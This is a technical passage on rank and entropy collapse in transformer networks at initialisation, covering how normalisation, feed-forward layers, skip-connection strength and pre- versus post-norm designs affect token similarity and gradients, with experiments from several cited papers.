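and then rescales each token to length one. A first token with a positive first coordinate converges to $(0,1)$. To see what happens to the second, take $w=2$, place the first token at $(0,1)$ already and start the second at $(-1,0)$. The cosine between them goes from 0 to −0.71, −0.85 and −0.86, and settles at −0.87, an angle of 150 degrees.

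Without normalisation, the same weights do cause collapse. Each layer halves the second token's first coordinate, which is all that keeps it from aligning with the first token, so both end up at $(0,1)$ after enough layers. When two tokens point in partly opposite directions, their average is short, and normalisation restores the coordinate that averaging reduced by rescaling the result to full length. For $w=2$, this prevents collapse from about 42 per cent of starting directions. From the rest, the second token still converges to $(0,1)$.

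Wu and colleagues extend the example to longer sequences. They prove that under a causal mask, some choice of weights gives stable configurations of every possible rank, meaning that tokens that reach one stay there. They also prove that, with the same weights, a set of inputs of positive measure never converges to rank one. In simulations, however, only a small region of inputs led to these configurations. The result shows that normalisation can matter, but it relies on carefully chosen weights, repeated at every layer.

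With independent random weights, by contrast, normalising tokens of nearly equal length changes no angle, so it cannot undo attention's effect on their cosines. It mainly holds the score variance constant, which made the collapse slightly less complete in the earlier calculation with 1,024 tokens.

One measurement seems to contradict this. Wu and colleagues found that the spread stayed well above zero in untrained BERT models with only attention and layer normalisation. Part of the explanation may be that they measured absolute spread, which can be large even when tokens are nearly parallel. For 128 normalised tokens of width 768, a cosine of 0.99 still gives a spread of about 31. Dropout, which randomly zeroes a tenth of BERT's entries during training, could also have kept the tokens apart. If it was active, even identical tokens would come out with a cosine of about 0.9. The usual software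 leaves dropout on in a newly built model and turns it off when loading a trained one. This is only a guess, but repeating the measurement with dropout off and cosines in place of absolute spread would settle it.

### Feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer cannot mix tokens, but it can change the angles between them. Dong and colleagues estimate its effect using its Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constant in their cubic bound becomes $4\beta H\lambda/\sqrt{d_k}$, and they conclude that more powerful feed-forward layers slow the collapse.

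This conclusion doesn't follow from the bound, because a larger $\lambda$ raises only the upper limit on the spread, and the spread may stay far below that limit. For example, a layer without biases might apply a random matrix, then the ReLU function (which replaces negative entries with zero), then a second random matrix. Multiplying both matrices by 10 makes $\lambda$ 100 times larger but leaves every cosine at the output unchanged.

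For wide layers, the effect on the cosine has an exact formula, which Giorlandino and Goldt use in their theory. Random matrices preserve cosines on average, so only the ReLU matters, and it changes a cosine $c$ to

$$f(c)=\frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)\right).$$

This is larger than $c$ for every $c$ below 1, so a ReLU layer makes tokens more alike. This happens because ReLU leaves only non-negative entries, and vectors with such entries cannot point in opposite directions. Random biases raise the cosine further because they add the same vector to every token.

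Many recent language models use a SwiGLU layer instead. It applies two random matrices to each token, passes one result through the smooth function SiLU, multiplies the two results entry by entry and applies a third matrix. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* derives the layer's effect with a skip connection around it. Removing the skip connection from that formula gives a new cosine of $c\,m(c)/m(1)$, where $m(c)$ is the average product of the SiLU outputs for two tokens at cosine $c$. The table uses the same initial variance as that paper, one third of the usual $1/d$.

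| Cosine before | After a ReLU layer | After a SwiGLU layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.98 |

The SwiGLU layer works against collapse because it roughly squares the cosine between two tokens. The inner product of two outputs contains the cosine once through each of the two matrices. In a network with skip connections the effect is tiny, at most about 0.011 per layer in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, because at that initialisation the layer's output has only about 1 per cent of the squared size of its input. Without a skip connection, the next layer receives only the SwiGLU output, so the full effect remains.

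SwiGLU layers still counteract attention too weakly to prevent rank collapse in a skipless transformer with a long context. With 1,024 orthogonal tokens, unit score variance and a normalisation layer before each attention layer, the first attention layer raises the cosine between tokens to 0.37, and a SwiGLU layer lowers it to 0.14. The second attention layer raises it to 0.993. The next SwiGLU layer about doubles the gap between the cosine and 1, which lowers the cosine to 0.985, but the third attention layer then shrinks that gap to less than a thousandth of its size. With ReLU layers instead of SwiGLU, the cosine after the second attention layer is 0.9997.

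In Dong and colleagues' experiment with two points on a circle, a feed-forward layer stopped or greatly slowed the merging. However, they had trained that layer to move the points along separate arcs, so its weights were far from random. Activation functions designed to preserve cosines, covered in a later section, can also do better than ReLU.

### How strong a skip connection has to be

Dong and colleagues proved that, with skip connections, infinitely many choices of weights keep the token spread at or above its initial value at every depth. Their example sets all value weights to zero, which turns attention off. Collapse is therefore no longer inevitable, but the result doesn't predict what happens with random weights, and they left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

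They suspected that short paths through the network prevent the collapse. A network of $L$ layers with $H$ heads and skip connections has $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths that pass through exactly $l$ attention layers. The six-layer, two-head networks that they trained to memorise labels and sort letters have 729 paths, and only 12 of these pass through exactly one attention layer. As described earlier, samples of such short paths predicted well on their own, while samples of long paths did barely better than chance. The path that skips every attention layer carried no useful information about the task, so the network needs to do some mixing between tokens as well as preserve the input.

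Cirrincione states a stronger-sounding theorem, that a skip connection around attention raises the rank of almost every input without full rank. But inputs without full rank have measure zero among all inputs, so a claim about "almost every" input in this sense can hold even if it fails for all of them. For example, identical tokens stay identical when attention's output is added to them, whatever the weights.

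A simple calculation gives the strength needed at initialisation. Let $k$ be the strength of the skip connection relative to the attention branch, so that $k=1$ in the standard design. Under uniform attention, the branch adds the same vector to every token. The differences between tokens then keep their size relative to the skip connection while the shared part grows. For a long sequence whose tokens have equal lengths and a common positive cosine $c$, one layer gives

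$$\frac{1-c'}{c'} = \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}\cdot\frac{1-c}{c}.$$

The factor is below 1 for every finite $k$, so a fixed $k$ only delays the collapse. With $k=1$, the ratio shrinks by a factor of $2^L$ after $L$ layers. With $k=\sqrt L$, the product of the $L$ factors approaches $1/e\approx0.37$ as the depth grows, and the cosine converges to a value below 1.

Noci and colleagues proved two results for blocks with uniform attention, linear feed-forward layers and no normalisation. They leave the skip connection at full strength and multiply each branch by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is a nonzero constant, the average correlation tends to 1 with depth, even with skip connections at every layer. If $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt L$, the average correlation tends to a limit that depends on the input and equals 1 only if the tokens were aligned at the start. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt L$, that limit is 0.23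 for long sequences whose tokens start with a cosine similarity of 0.1. Uniform attention is the worst case for a single layer, so real networks may collapse a little more slowly.

Giorlandino and Goldt scale the skip connection instead and include normalisation and ReLU layers. They too find that the minimum skip strength depends on depth, whereas the threshold for entropy collapse does not. In the attention-only formula above, $k$ must be about 3.5 for 12 layers and 7.7 for 60 to keep the ratio above about $1/e$ of its initial value. ReLU layers raise the cosine further, so a complete block needs a somewhat larger $k$. Their calculated cosines closely matched those measured in an untrained BERT model at several skip strengths on text from TinyStories. A strong skip connection prevents rank collapse but not entropy collapse, because it doesn't change the concentrated attention pattern.

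**Lambda-skips.** Arangath Joseph and colleagues look for a strength that guarantees safety for any weights of a given size. Their layer computes $\lambda X + AXW^V$ and then rescales each token to length one. They state that the squared spread after $L$ layers is at least $a^L$ times its initial value, for a chosen rate $a<1$, if

$$\lambda^2 > a\,(SC+|\lambda|)^2$$

and the initial spread is large enough. Here $S$ bounds the Frobenius norm of the value matrices, and $C$ that of the attention matrices, which is at most $\sqrt n$.

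The requirement on the initial spread makes the guarantee unusable in practice. The squared spread of $n$ tokens of unit length cannot exceed $n$, and their condition can then hold for a positive $\lambda$ only if

$$\lambda > \frac{2\,d\,S\,C}{a^L(1-a)}.$$

For 12 layers of width 768, 128 tokens, value weights of variance $1/d$ and the most favourable $a$, this means a skip connection more than 16 million times its standard strength. The proof also assumes that rescaling tokens can shrink the spread between them by at most a certain factor. This is false for the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, which become identical when rescaled. With such a strong skip connection, the layers hardly change the tokens, so the conclusion may well still hold, but it would be of little use.

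Their experiments show that much smaller values are enough, as they acknowledge. They varied $\lambda$ in two trained models, ALBERT and the state space model Mamba-2, which replaces attention with a recurrent layer. In both, a $\lambda$ close to zero gave a very small spread even with layer normalisation. Without its gates, which multiply each layer's output by a function of its input, Mamba-2 collapsed even at the standard $\lambda=1$.

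Negative values of $\lambda$ preserved more spread than positive ones. At a random initialisation the sign should make no difference, because a value matrix $W^V$ is as likely as $-W^V$. The advantage must therefore come from the trained weights or from the fixed structure of the recurrent layer. The paper illustrates the effect of a fixed structure with two tokens and a recurrent layer without gates, with normalisation after each layer. If the tokens start with a positive cosine, each layer multiplies the ratio that separates them by $(\lambda+1)/(\lambda+2)$. For $\lambda=100$ this factor is 0.99, so the tokens still merge eventually. For $\lambda<-1.5$ its absolute value exceeds 1, and the tokens stay apart.

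### Normalisation before or after the skip connection

Post-norm designs rescale the token vectors to the same length at every layer, so the attention branch always contributes the same share and $k$ stays constant. In pre-norm designs, each branch adds a vector of about the same size to a growing sum along the skip connections, so the skip connection becomes relatively stronger with depth. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* gives the relative squared size of the attention branch at layer $\ell$ as proportional to $1/\ell$ for pre-norm and constant for post-norm.

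This changes the rate of collapse from exponential to roughly $1/L$. The table applies the uniform-attention calculation, without feed-forward layers, to a long sequence whose tokens start at a cosine similarity of 0.1.

| Attention layers | No skip | Post-norm, $k=1$ | Pre-norm | Post-norm, $k=\sqrt L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 1 | above 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

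Giorlandino and Goldt's full calculation, which includes feed-forward layers, also predicts that rank collapse happens much later with pre-norm than with post-norm. Pre-norm delays the collapse without any adjustment for depth, but at 60 layers it still leaves tokens far more alike than they would be with a skip connection scaled to the depth.

*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (August 2026) tests the mechanism in 48-layer causal language models of width 512. Its theory replaces the attention matrix with a uniform average over each token and its predecessors. At the paper's initial variances, the squared size of the attention branch is at most about a ninth of its input's. The formulas then predict that, at a similarity of 0.5, one attention layer in a post-norm network raises similarity by about 0.026 and one SwiGLU layer lowers it by about 0.003, so the net effect is an increase. Measurements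 at initialisation agreed with the direction and approximate size of both effects, though the match for attention was visibly inexact.

Subtracting the uniform average from each attention matrix at initialisation provides better evidence of the cause. As the experimenters subtracted more of the average, the growth in similarity fell steadily, and subtracting all of it removed most of the growth. The remaining random variation around the average contributed little to the merging.

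High initial cosine similarity did not always prevent training. The same post-norm model trained stably for 40,000 steps at a maximum learning rate of 0.0006 but collapsed within a few thousand steps at 0.0008. Initial similarity alone therefore cannot determine whether a post-norm network with skip connections will train.

The choice between pre-norm and post-norm hardly matters in a skipless transformer. Without skip connections, both designs alternate normalisation with attention and feed-forward layers in the same order, and they differ only in whether a normalisation layer comes at the beginning or the end. The advantage of pre-norm comes entirely from the growing sum along the skip connections.

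## Checking which gradients survive

Rank collapse at initialisation would matter less if the first training steps could undo it, which depends on the gradients. In a collapsed network, the query and key gradients vanish, though the value gradients can look normal.

### Why identical tokens leave queries and keys nothing to learn

If every token is the same vector $x$, row $i$ of $AX$ is $\sum_j A_{ij}x = x$ whatever the attention weights are, so the query and key gradients are exactly zero.

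When the tokens differ, the gradient depends on how far apart they are. Write $x_j$ for token $j$ as a column and $m_i=\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$ for the average that token $i$ receives. Raising the score of token $l$ moves this average towards $x_l$, at a rate of $A_{il}(x_l-m_i)$. For a single head, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W^Q}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_i x_i\, g_i^\top W^{V\top} C_i\, W^K,\qquad C_i=\sum_j A_{ij}(x_j-m_i)(x_j-m_i)^\top,$$

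where $\mathcal L$ is the error and $g_i$ its gradient with respect to row $i$ of $S=AXW^V$. The matrix $C_i$ is the covariance of the tokens, weighted by the attention of token $i$. It contains the differences between tokens twice, so halving them cuts it to a quarter. In the two-token example with recomputed attention, it falls from 0.42 in the first layer to less than a ten-millionth in the fifth. It is also zero when token $i$ gives all its attention to a single token, so complete entropy collapse removes the query and key gradients too.

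Noci and colleagues derived the version for uniform attention, in which every $C_i$ equals the ordinary centred covariance of the tokens. If the value and key weights have variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_k^2$, the expected squared sensitivity of the layer's output to the query weights is

$$\mathbb E\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W^Q}\right\|_F^2=\frac{\sigma_v^2\sigma_k^2 d}{n^2}\,\mathbb E\!\left[\|X\|_F^2\,\big\|X^\top X-n\bar x\bar x^\top\big\|_F^2\right].$$

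They add that the covariance is zero for any $X$ of rank one, which is true only if the tokens also have equal lengths. For example, the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ are parallel, but they differ from their mean and so still produce a gradient. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes identical tokens.

### The imbalance between values and queries

For tokens with normally distributed entries of variance $\sigma_x^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two tokens, Noci and colleagues obtain, with $d_k=d$,

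$$\mathbb E\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W^V}\right\|_F^2=\sigma_x^2d^2\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big),$$

$$\mathbb E\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W^Q}\right\|_F^2=\sigma_x^6\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\rho)^2\,d(n+d).$$

The value gradient grows as tokens become more similar because vectors that point the same way don't cancel when averaged. The table gives both squared gradient norms for 128 tokens, relative to those for uncorrelated tokens, and the ratio of the unsquared norms at a width of 512.

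| Cosine between tokens | Squared query gradient | Squared value gradient | Query norm divided by value norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.37 | 0.40 | 48 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1/100 | 115 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 1/10,000 | 127 | 0.001 |

The value gradient grows by at most a factor of $n$, so it doesn't explode. It also carries little information. With identical tokens, the gradient of the value weights is $x\sum_i g_i^\top$, which sums the errors from all positions. The network can then learn only a single output that suits every position, which for a language model means the overall frequency of each token. The collapsed networks in *Force without transmission* had a loss of 7.55 to 7.63 nats, close to the 7.64 nats of a model that predicts from these frequencies alone.

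The gradients also depend on token length. The squared query gradient contains the sixth power of $\sigma_x$, and the squared value gradient only the second. In the earlier example of 1,024 orthogonal tokens without normalisation, the squared token length falls to 0.0027 of its initial value in the first layer. This alone multiplies the squared query gradient in the second layer by about $2\times10^{-8}$, and the squared value gradient by 0.0027.

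### Gradient descent and Adam

Plain gradient descent moves each weight by its gradient times a shared learning rate. At a cosine of 0.99, a rate that works for the value weights moves the query weights about a thousand times less. A rate high enough for the query weights would probably make the value weights diverge.

The optimiser Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so weights with small gradients still take steps of normal length. In a small transformer, Noci and colleagues found that Adam's effective learning rate was higher for queries than for values throughout training. They also trained German-to-English translation models, all with skip connections, and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Plain stochastic gradient descent reached 31.4 with post-norm, and 32.8 without normalisation and with scaled-down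 branches. Multiplying the attention scores by a constant chosen to even out the gradients raised this to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 of Adam with post-norm. This supports the idea that uneven gradients are one reason for Adam's advantage, but multiplying the attention scores also sharpens the attention, which could explain part of the gain.

Adam cannot compensate for a nearly vanished gradient, because it adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the number it divides the gradient by. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks in *Force without transmission*, the query and key gradient had a norm below $10^{-6}$ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. Spread evenly over a block's 32,768 query and key weights, a norm of $10^{-6}$ is about $5\times10^{-9}$ per weight, which is smaller than the usual constant, so Adam's steps shrink too. These networks were trained with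 a variant of Adam, and none of the 18 recovered without treatment.

### Vanishing gradients when tokens still differ

Giorlandino and Goldt go further and find that query and key gradients vanish below the critical weight scale even if the tokens are distinct. Take tokens with a mean squared entry of 1 and a common cosine $c$, and let $Y$ and $Y_3$ be the sums of the squared and cubed attention weights in a row. Summing the squared entries of $C_i$ gives a squared query gradient proportional to

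$$(1-c)^2\left(Y-2Y_3+Y^2\right).$$

The published formula has $c(1-c)Y^2$ as its last term instead of $(1-c)^2Y^2$. This must be a mistake, because it gives a negative squared norm when the tokens are orthogonal and one token gets all the attention. The conclusion still holds with the corrected term, because $Y$ and $Y_3$ both tend to zero below the critical scale as the context grows. In simulations with 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the measured query gradients approached zero below half the critical scale, as the theory predicts.

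"Vanish" overstates what happens at practical lengths. With 1,024 orthogonal tokens and unit score variance, the expression in brackets is about 0.0027, compared with 0.25 for a token that divides its attention equally between two others. That makes the gradient norm about ten times smaller. The layer's output shrinks in the same proportion, so a normalisation layer after the attention can cancel the effect by rescaling the output and its gradient.

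The cancellation fails once tokens share a direction, because the output then keeps its length while the query gradient shrinks. In a skipless attention-only network with normalisation before each attention layer, the ratio of the squared query gradient to the squared output length is about 1 in the first layer, 0.002 in the second and $10^{-9}$ in the third. These figures exclude any change in the gradient as it propagates back from the output.

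Ordinary transformers train even though small weights make these gradients vanish and large ones cause entropy collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt attribute this to the skip connections. Their result assumes that every pair of tokens has the same inner product, which holds only at initialisation. On the first backward pass, the token embeddings receive a gradient through the skip connections, whatever the scale of the query and key weights. After the first update, the inner products are no longer all equal, so the result no longer applies.

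A skipless transformer lacks this route, so the gradient reaches the embeddings only through the attention layers. Near-uniform attention gives almost the same gradient vector to every position, so a single text moves all its token embeddings in almost the same direction. That direction differs between texts, so the embeddings might still separate over many batches, but Giorlandino and Goldt do not analyse this case.

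In *Force without transmission*, restoring the skip connections of the collapsed networks to full strength raised the query and key gradients by a factor of at least about $10^7$ in every block, before any weight had changed. When training began with the networks still collapsed and the connections returned gradually, all 18 networks recovered their rank.

### What happens to gradients on the way down

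Backpropagation through an attention layer multiplies the token gradients by $A^\top$, if we ignore the small contribution of the attention scores. Under uniform attention, every position then receives the mean of all positions' gradients, just as every position receives the mean of all tokens in the forward pass.

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, tracks the size of gradients with the averaged partial Jacobian norm,

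$$\mathcal J^{L,\ell}=\frac{1}{nd}\,\mathbb E\left\|\frac{\partial X_L}{\partial X_\ell}\right\|_F^2.$$

This is the average factor by which the squared length of a randomly directed gradient grows between layer $L$ and layer $\ell$. In Alekseev's recurrence, each layer multiplies the norm by 1 plus a contribution from its branch, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. Attention adds a further term for correlations between positions.

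Alekseev studies only networks with skip connections, but dropping the 1 gives the skipless case. With uniform attention and weights that preserve lengths, the squared gradient norm falls by a factor of $n$ at the topmost attention layer and doesn't change in the layers below. With 1,024 tokens, the norm itself falls by a factor of 32, and the remaining gradient is the same for every position. A plot of gradient norm by layer can therefore be almost flat even though the lower layers receive no position-specific gradient.

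In the collapsed 12-block networks of *Force without transmission*, by contrast, the gradient on the attention weights fell from 0.008 in the last block to $10^{-8}$ in the first. The collapsed networks had already learned the token frequencies. At that point the errors at different positions roughly cancel, leaving little gradient common to all of them. This may explain the difference, but the experiments did not test it.

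Alekseev finds that with skip connections and pre-norm, the squared gradient grows only as a power of depth. For a standard image transformer, his formula gives an exponent of 2/3, so the squared gradient at block 32 of 128 is about 2.5 times that at the last block. Replacing the normalisation layers with functions such as $\tanh(\alpha h)$ makes the squared gradient grow faster than any power. Predictions for middle and deep blocks were typically within 25 per cent of measurements on a 128-block model. The replacement also lets the token cosine settle below 1, at about 0.66 for the same initial weights, an advantage that depends on the skip connections.

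**Exploding value gradients.** Nait Saada and colleagues prove that in an attention-only network, the squared derivative of the output with respect to any layer's value weights grows at least as fast as $n^{L-1}$. This result depends on their giving the value weights a variance of 1 instead of $1/d$. They chose the larger variance to compensate for the shrinking differences between tokens, but it also makes the part all tokens share grow by a factor of $\sqrt d$ per layer.

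The derivative contains the other $L-1$ value matrices as factors, so returning to a variance of $1/d$ divides its square by $d^{L-1}$. This cancels the growth with $n$ because Nait Saada and colleagues keep $n/d$ fixed. In their model, the expected square is then $d\,\|A_L\cdots A_1X_0\|_F^2$ for every layer, which stays close to $d$ in a deep network with orthonormal inputs. The value gradients in this model therefore do not explode at the usual initialisation. Nait Saada and colleagues also state that Noci and colleagues showed that value gradients vanish, but in the formula above they grow with token similarity.

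**Loss of gradient rank.** A gradient of normal size can still be confined to a few directions. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) measures this in stacks of feed-forward blocks without attention, using the effective rank of the derivative of the output with respect to the input. In a 48-block ReLU network of width 256, the rank collapsed without skip connections. With a skip connection only at every fourth block, the rank fell across the blocks between connections and rose again at each connection.

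The cause is the same repeated multiplication by random matrices that lowers the stable rank of the tokens even without mixing. ReLU also blocks some directions entirely. For a product of $m$ wide, square random matrices, the stable rank is about $d\,m^m/(m+1)^{m+1}$. A 12-layer attention-only network without skip connections multiplies by 24 value and output matrices, so at width 512 their product has a stable rank of about 8. This loss occurs within each token's representation, so it adds to the effect of averaging between tokens.

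With skip connections, Everett finds that gradient rank still collapses under post-norm but levels off under pre-norm, where the skip connection becomes relatively stronger with depth. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* cites recent analyses that attribute vanishing gradients in deep post-norm networks to repeated normalisation, which removes the part of the gradient that points along the token vector. When Everett kept the rescaling but stopped normalisation from removing that part, the rank still collapsed. The removal is therefore not the cause of the rank collapse, though it could still contribute to shrinking gradients. In Everett's image classifiers, accuracy fell towards chance when the initial rank was 1 to 2 per cent of the width.

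### What to log on the first backward pass

A total gradient can hide blocks that receive almost nothing, so it is best to log the gradient of each weight matrix separately, in 32-bit precision and before any gradient clipping. In *Force without transmission*, one added penalty produced a gradient about 9 per cent as large as that of the main objective. The penalty's gradient was 0.34 in the first block of the 12-block networks but only 0.0006 in the last, where the collapse was completed.

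Backpropagating random vectors from the output and averaging the squared norms at each layer gives an estimate of the partial Jacobian norm. Alekseev used ten random draws for each network and several initialisations.

| Quantity | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key gradient norms divided by the value gradient norm, by layer | Falls steeply after the first layer while token cosines rise | Rank collapse |
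| Attention entropy, by layer | Near zero where query and key gradients are small | Entropy collapse |
| Mean token length, by layer | Query gradients fall with the cube of the length while cosines hold steady | Shrinking representations, not rank collapse |
| Token gradients, split into their mean over positions and the remainder | The remainder shrinks towards the input while the mean does not | Attention is averaging out the errors of individual positions |
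| Partial Jacobian norm | A sloping straight line on a logarithmic axis | Value or feed-forward weights too large or too small |
| Effective rank of the derivative of one token's output with respect to its input | Falls to a few per cent of the width | Loss of directions through repeated multiplication |
| Typical gradient of a single query weight | Below Adam's constant, usually $10^{-8}$ | Adam cannot make up for the small gradient |

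## Testing whether an unmodified network trains

A network that starts with nearly identical token representations and near-zero query and key gradients can still recover over thousands of training steps. Measurements at initialisation cannot rule this out, so several groups have trained skipless networks without any fix for rank collapse. Some of these networks only learned more slowly, while others learned almost nothing.

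### Removing every skip connection

He et al. trained a causal language model with 36 blocks, a width of 1,024, 8 heads and a context of 512 tokens on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They ran Adam for 100,000 steps of 16 sequences each, without dropout or weight decay, and tuned the maximum learning rate in every experiment. The standard pre-norm network reached a training loss of 1.76 nats. Without skip connections, the loss levelled off at around 7.5. Normalisation layers did not help, and neither did Deep Kernel Shaping, which reshapes the activation functions to control the lengths of vectors and the cosines between them in the feed-forward layers.

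The 36-block network's loss of 7.5 nats is equivalent to guessing among about 1,800 equally likely tokens. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a network that had learned nothing would score about 10.4. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone would score about 7.3 if those frequencies follow Zipf's law. The 36-block network had therefore probably learned little beyond how common each token is, like the collapsed networks in *Force without transmission*.

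In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji and colleagues trained ViT-Base, a 12-layer image classifier with a width of 768, for 300 epochs on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, removing every skip connection cut accuracy from 80.3 to 61.4 per cent. With SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system estimated from past gradients, the skipless network reached 77.0 per cent and the standard one 80.1. Changing the optimiser recovered 15.6 of the 18.9 points lost and made almost no difference to the standard network.

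### Removing only some of them

Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Always Skip Attention*, removed the attention skips and the feed-forward skips separately from ViT-Tiny, a 12-layer image classifier of width 192. On the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, removing the feed-forward skips lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent, and removing the attention skips lowered it by about 22 per cent. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet, the network without attention skips failed to train. Its loss fell slowly and then diverged after 30 of the 100 epochs.

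In the same test on ConvMixer, which mixes image patches by convolution instead of attention, removing the skip connections changed accuracy by less than 0.2 per cent. So mixing tokens is not harmful in itself. Random convolution weights can be positive or negative and don't sum to one, so unlike softmax attention, they don't pull all patches towards a common average. The comparison is imperfect because ConvMixer also uses a different kind of normalisation.

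He and colleagues also varied the two kinds of skip connection separately in their language model, apparently after repairing its attention. Removing either kind slowed training by a similar amount. If the attention was repaired, this suggests that attention skips matter so much more in ViT-Tiny because its ordinary attention makes token representations more alike.

| Network and measure | Skips removed | With all skips | After removal |
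|---|---|---|---|
| 36-block language model, training loss, Adam | all | 1.76 | about 7.5 |
| ViT-Base on ImageNet, accuracy, AdamW | all | 80.3% | 61.4% |
| ViT-Base on ImageNet, accuracy, SOAP | all | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, accuracy | feed-forward | baseline | about 2% lower |
| ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10, accuracy | attention | baseline | about 22% lower |
| ViT-Tiny on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy | attention | 43.0% | failed to train |

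### A single layer

Removing skip connections can slow training even in a network with one layer, where tokens have had no depth over which to merge. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, analyse such a network under plain gradient descent. From suitable starting weights, each step shrinks the squared error by at least a constant factor. The guaranteed speed depends mainly on

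$$\frac{\min_p \sigma_{\min}^2(Z_p)}{\max_p \|Z_p\|_2},\qquad Z_p = A_pX_pW^V+\beta X_p,$$

where $p$ runs over the training examples, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value and $\beta$ is the strength of the skip connection. If attention is exactly uniform and $\beta=0$, all rows of $Z_p$ are equal, $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero and the theorem guarantees no progress.

The test used weather measurements from Jena, Germany, with the same $\beta$ for both skip connections. Training was slowest without skip connections and sped up as $\beta$ increased.

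| Skip strength $\beta$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at initialisation | $7.7\times10^{-14}$ | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

These figures support the explanation less than they seem to. Multiplying $Z_p$ by a constant multiplies the ratio by the same constant, and the ratio is exactly proportional to $\beta$ for $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.75. Over that range, the skip connection may only be making the layer's output larger without improving its conditioning (how evenly its singular values are spread). Only the network with $\beta=0$ clearly has a badly conditioned output. Its tiny ratio means the theorem guarantees almost no progress, but the network may still learn faster than that.

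Qin and colleagues also compared networks of 2, 6 and 10 layers on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The networks with skip connections had lower training error at every depth, and their error fell with depth. But all the networks started from the first layers of a trained GPT-2, so the comparison is weak evidence about random initialisation.

### Tests that keep the skip connections

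Other experiments test whether the similarity between tokens at initialisation predicts training. They vary this similarity but keep the skip connections, so none of them involves training a skipless transformer.

Noci and colleagues found that deeper networks have more difficulty escaping collapse in translation models of 6 to 24 layers. Giorlandino and Goldt used their theory to divide the possible settings of a 60-layer BERT model into rank-collapse, entropy-collapse and trainable regions. They then trained the model on TinyStories from two initialisations in each region. The four runs that started in a collapsed state failed to train, as the theory predicted.

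Two starting points per region are too few to show exactly where training begins to fail. Changing the strength of the skip connections also changes how gradients reach the lower layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of token similarity. A preliminary 30-layer test by Giorlandino and Goldt comes closer to isolating it, because they changed only the averaging and left the skip connections alone. They subtracted the mean over the sequence from each attention layer's output, and the model trained in settings where standard attention failed.

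Cowsik and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, predict the final test loss from two rates calculated at initialisation. These are the rate at which the angles between tokens approach their limiting value and the rate at which gradients grow or shrink from layer to layer. The loss was lowest when both rates were close to zero. This is good evidence that the initial state matters, and it lets practitioners reject bad settings before training. It's weaker evidence about what causes high loss, because both rates depend on the same skip strengths and weight variances.

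### Is rank collapse the cause?

Wrong vector lengths cannot explain why the 36-block language model failed to train, because normalisation layers reset the lengths in every block and the loss still stalled. The feed-forward layers are also an unlikely cause, since reshaping their activation functions made no difference.

The strongest evidence that attention stops the unmodified network from training is that the same 36 blocks did train after He and colleagues changed how attention behaves at initialisation, which they did in three different ways. The directions lost through repeated multiplication by random matrices seem to matter much less. In networks with the changed attention, replacing normally distributed weights with orthogonal ones, which avoid this problem, lowered the training loss by only about 0.15.

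These experiments show that the problem lies in attention, but they don't show directly that merged tokens stop training. The evidence that tokens merge in these designs comes from a calculation with 100 tokens for infinitely wide, attention-only networks.

Another of their results suggests that merging tokens does matter, whichever layer merges them, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of vanishing gradients. With repaired attention but ordinary sigmoid activations, the loss again stalled at about 7.4, with or without normalisation. A sigmoid makes tokens more alike, as ReLU does, but much more strongly. In a wide network, a single sigmoid layer raises the cosine between perpendicular tokens from 0 to 0.85. Each further layer shrinks the gap between the cosine and 1 to about 0.15 of its previous size, so the feed-forward layers alone would merge the tokens within a few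 blocks. Each sigmoid layer also multiplies the squared gradient by about 0.15, so the gradient vanishes over 36 blocks.

*Always Skip Attention* and *Cutting the Skip* offer a different explanation, which is poor conditioning. The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Gradient descent is slow when this number is large for the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. In a trained ViT-Tiny with skip connections, Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues found that the output of attention had a condition number of nearly one million before the skip connection added the input to it, and around one thousand afterwards.

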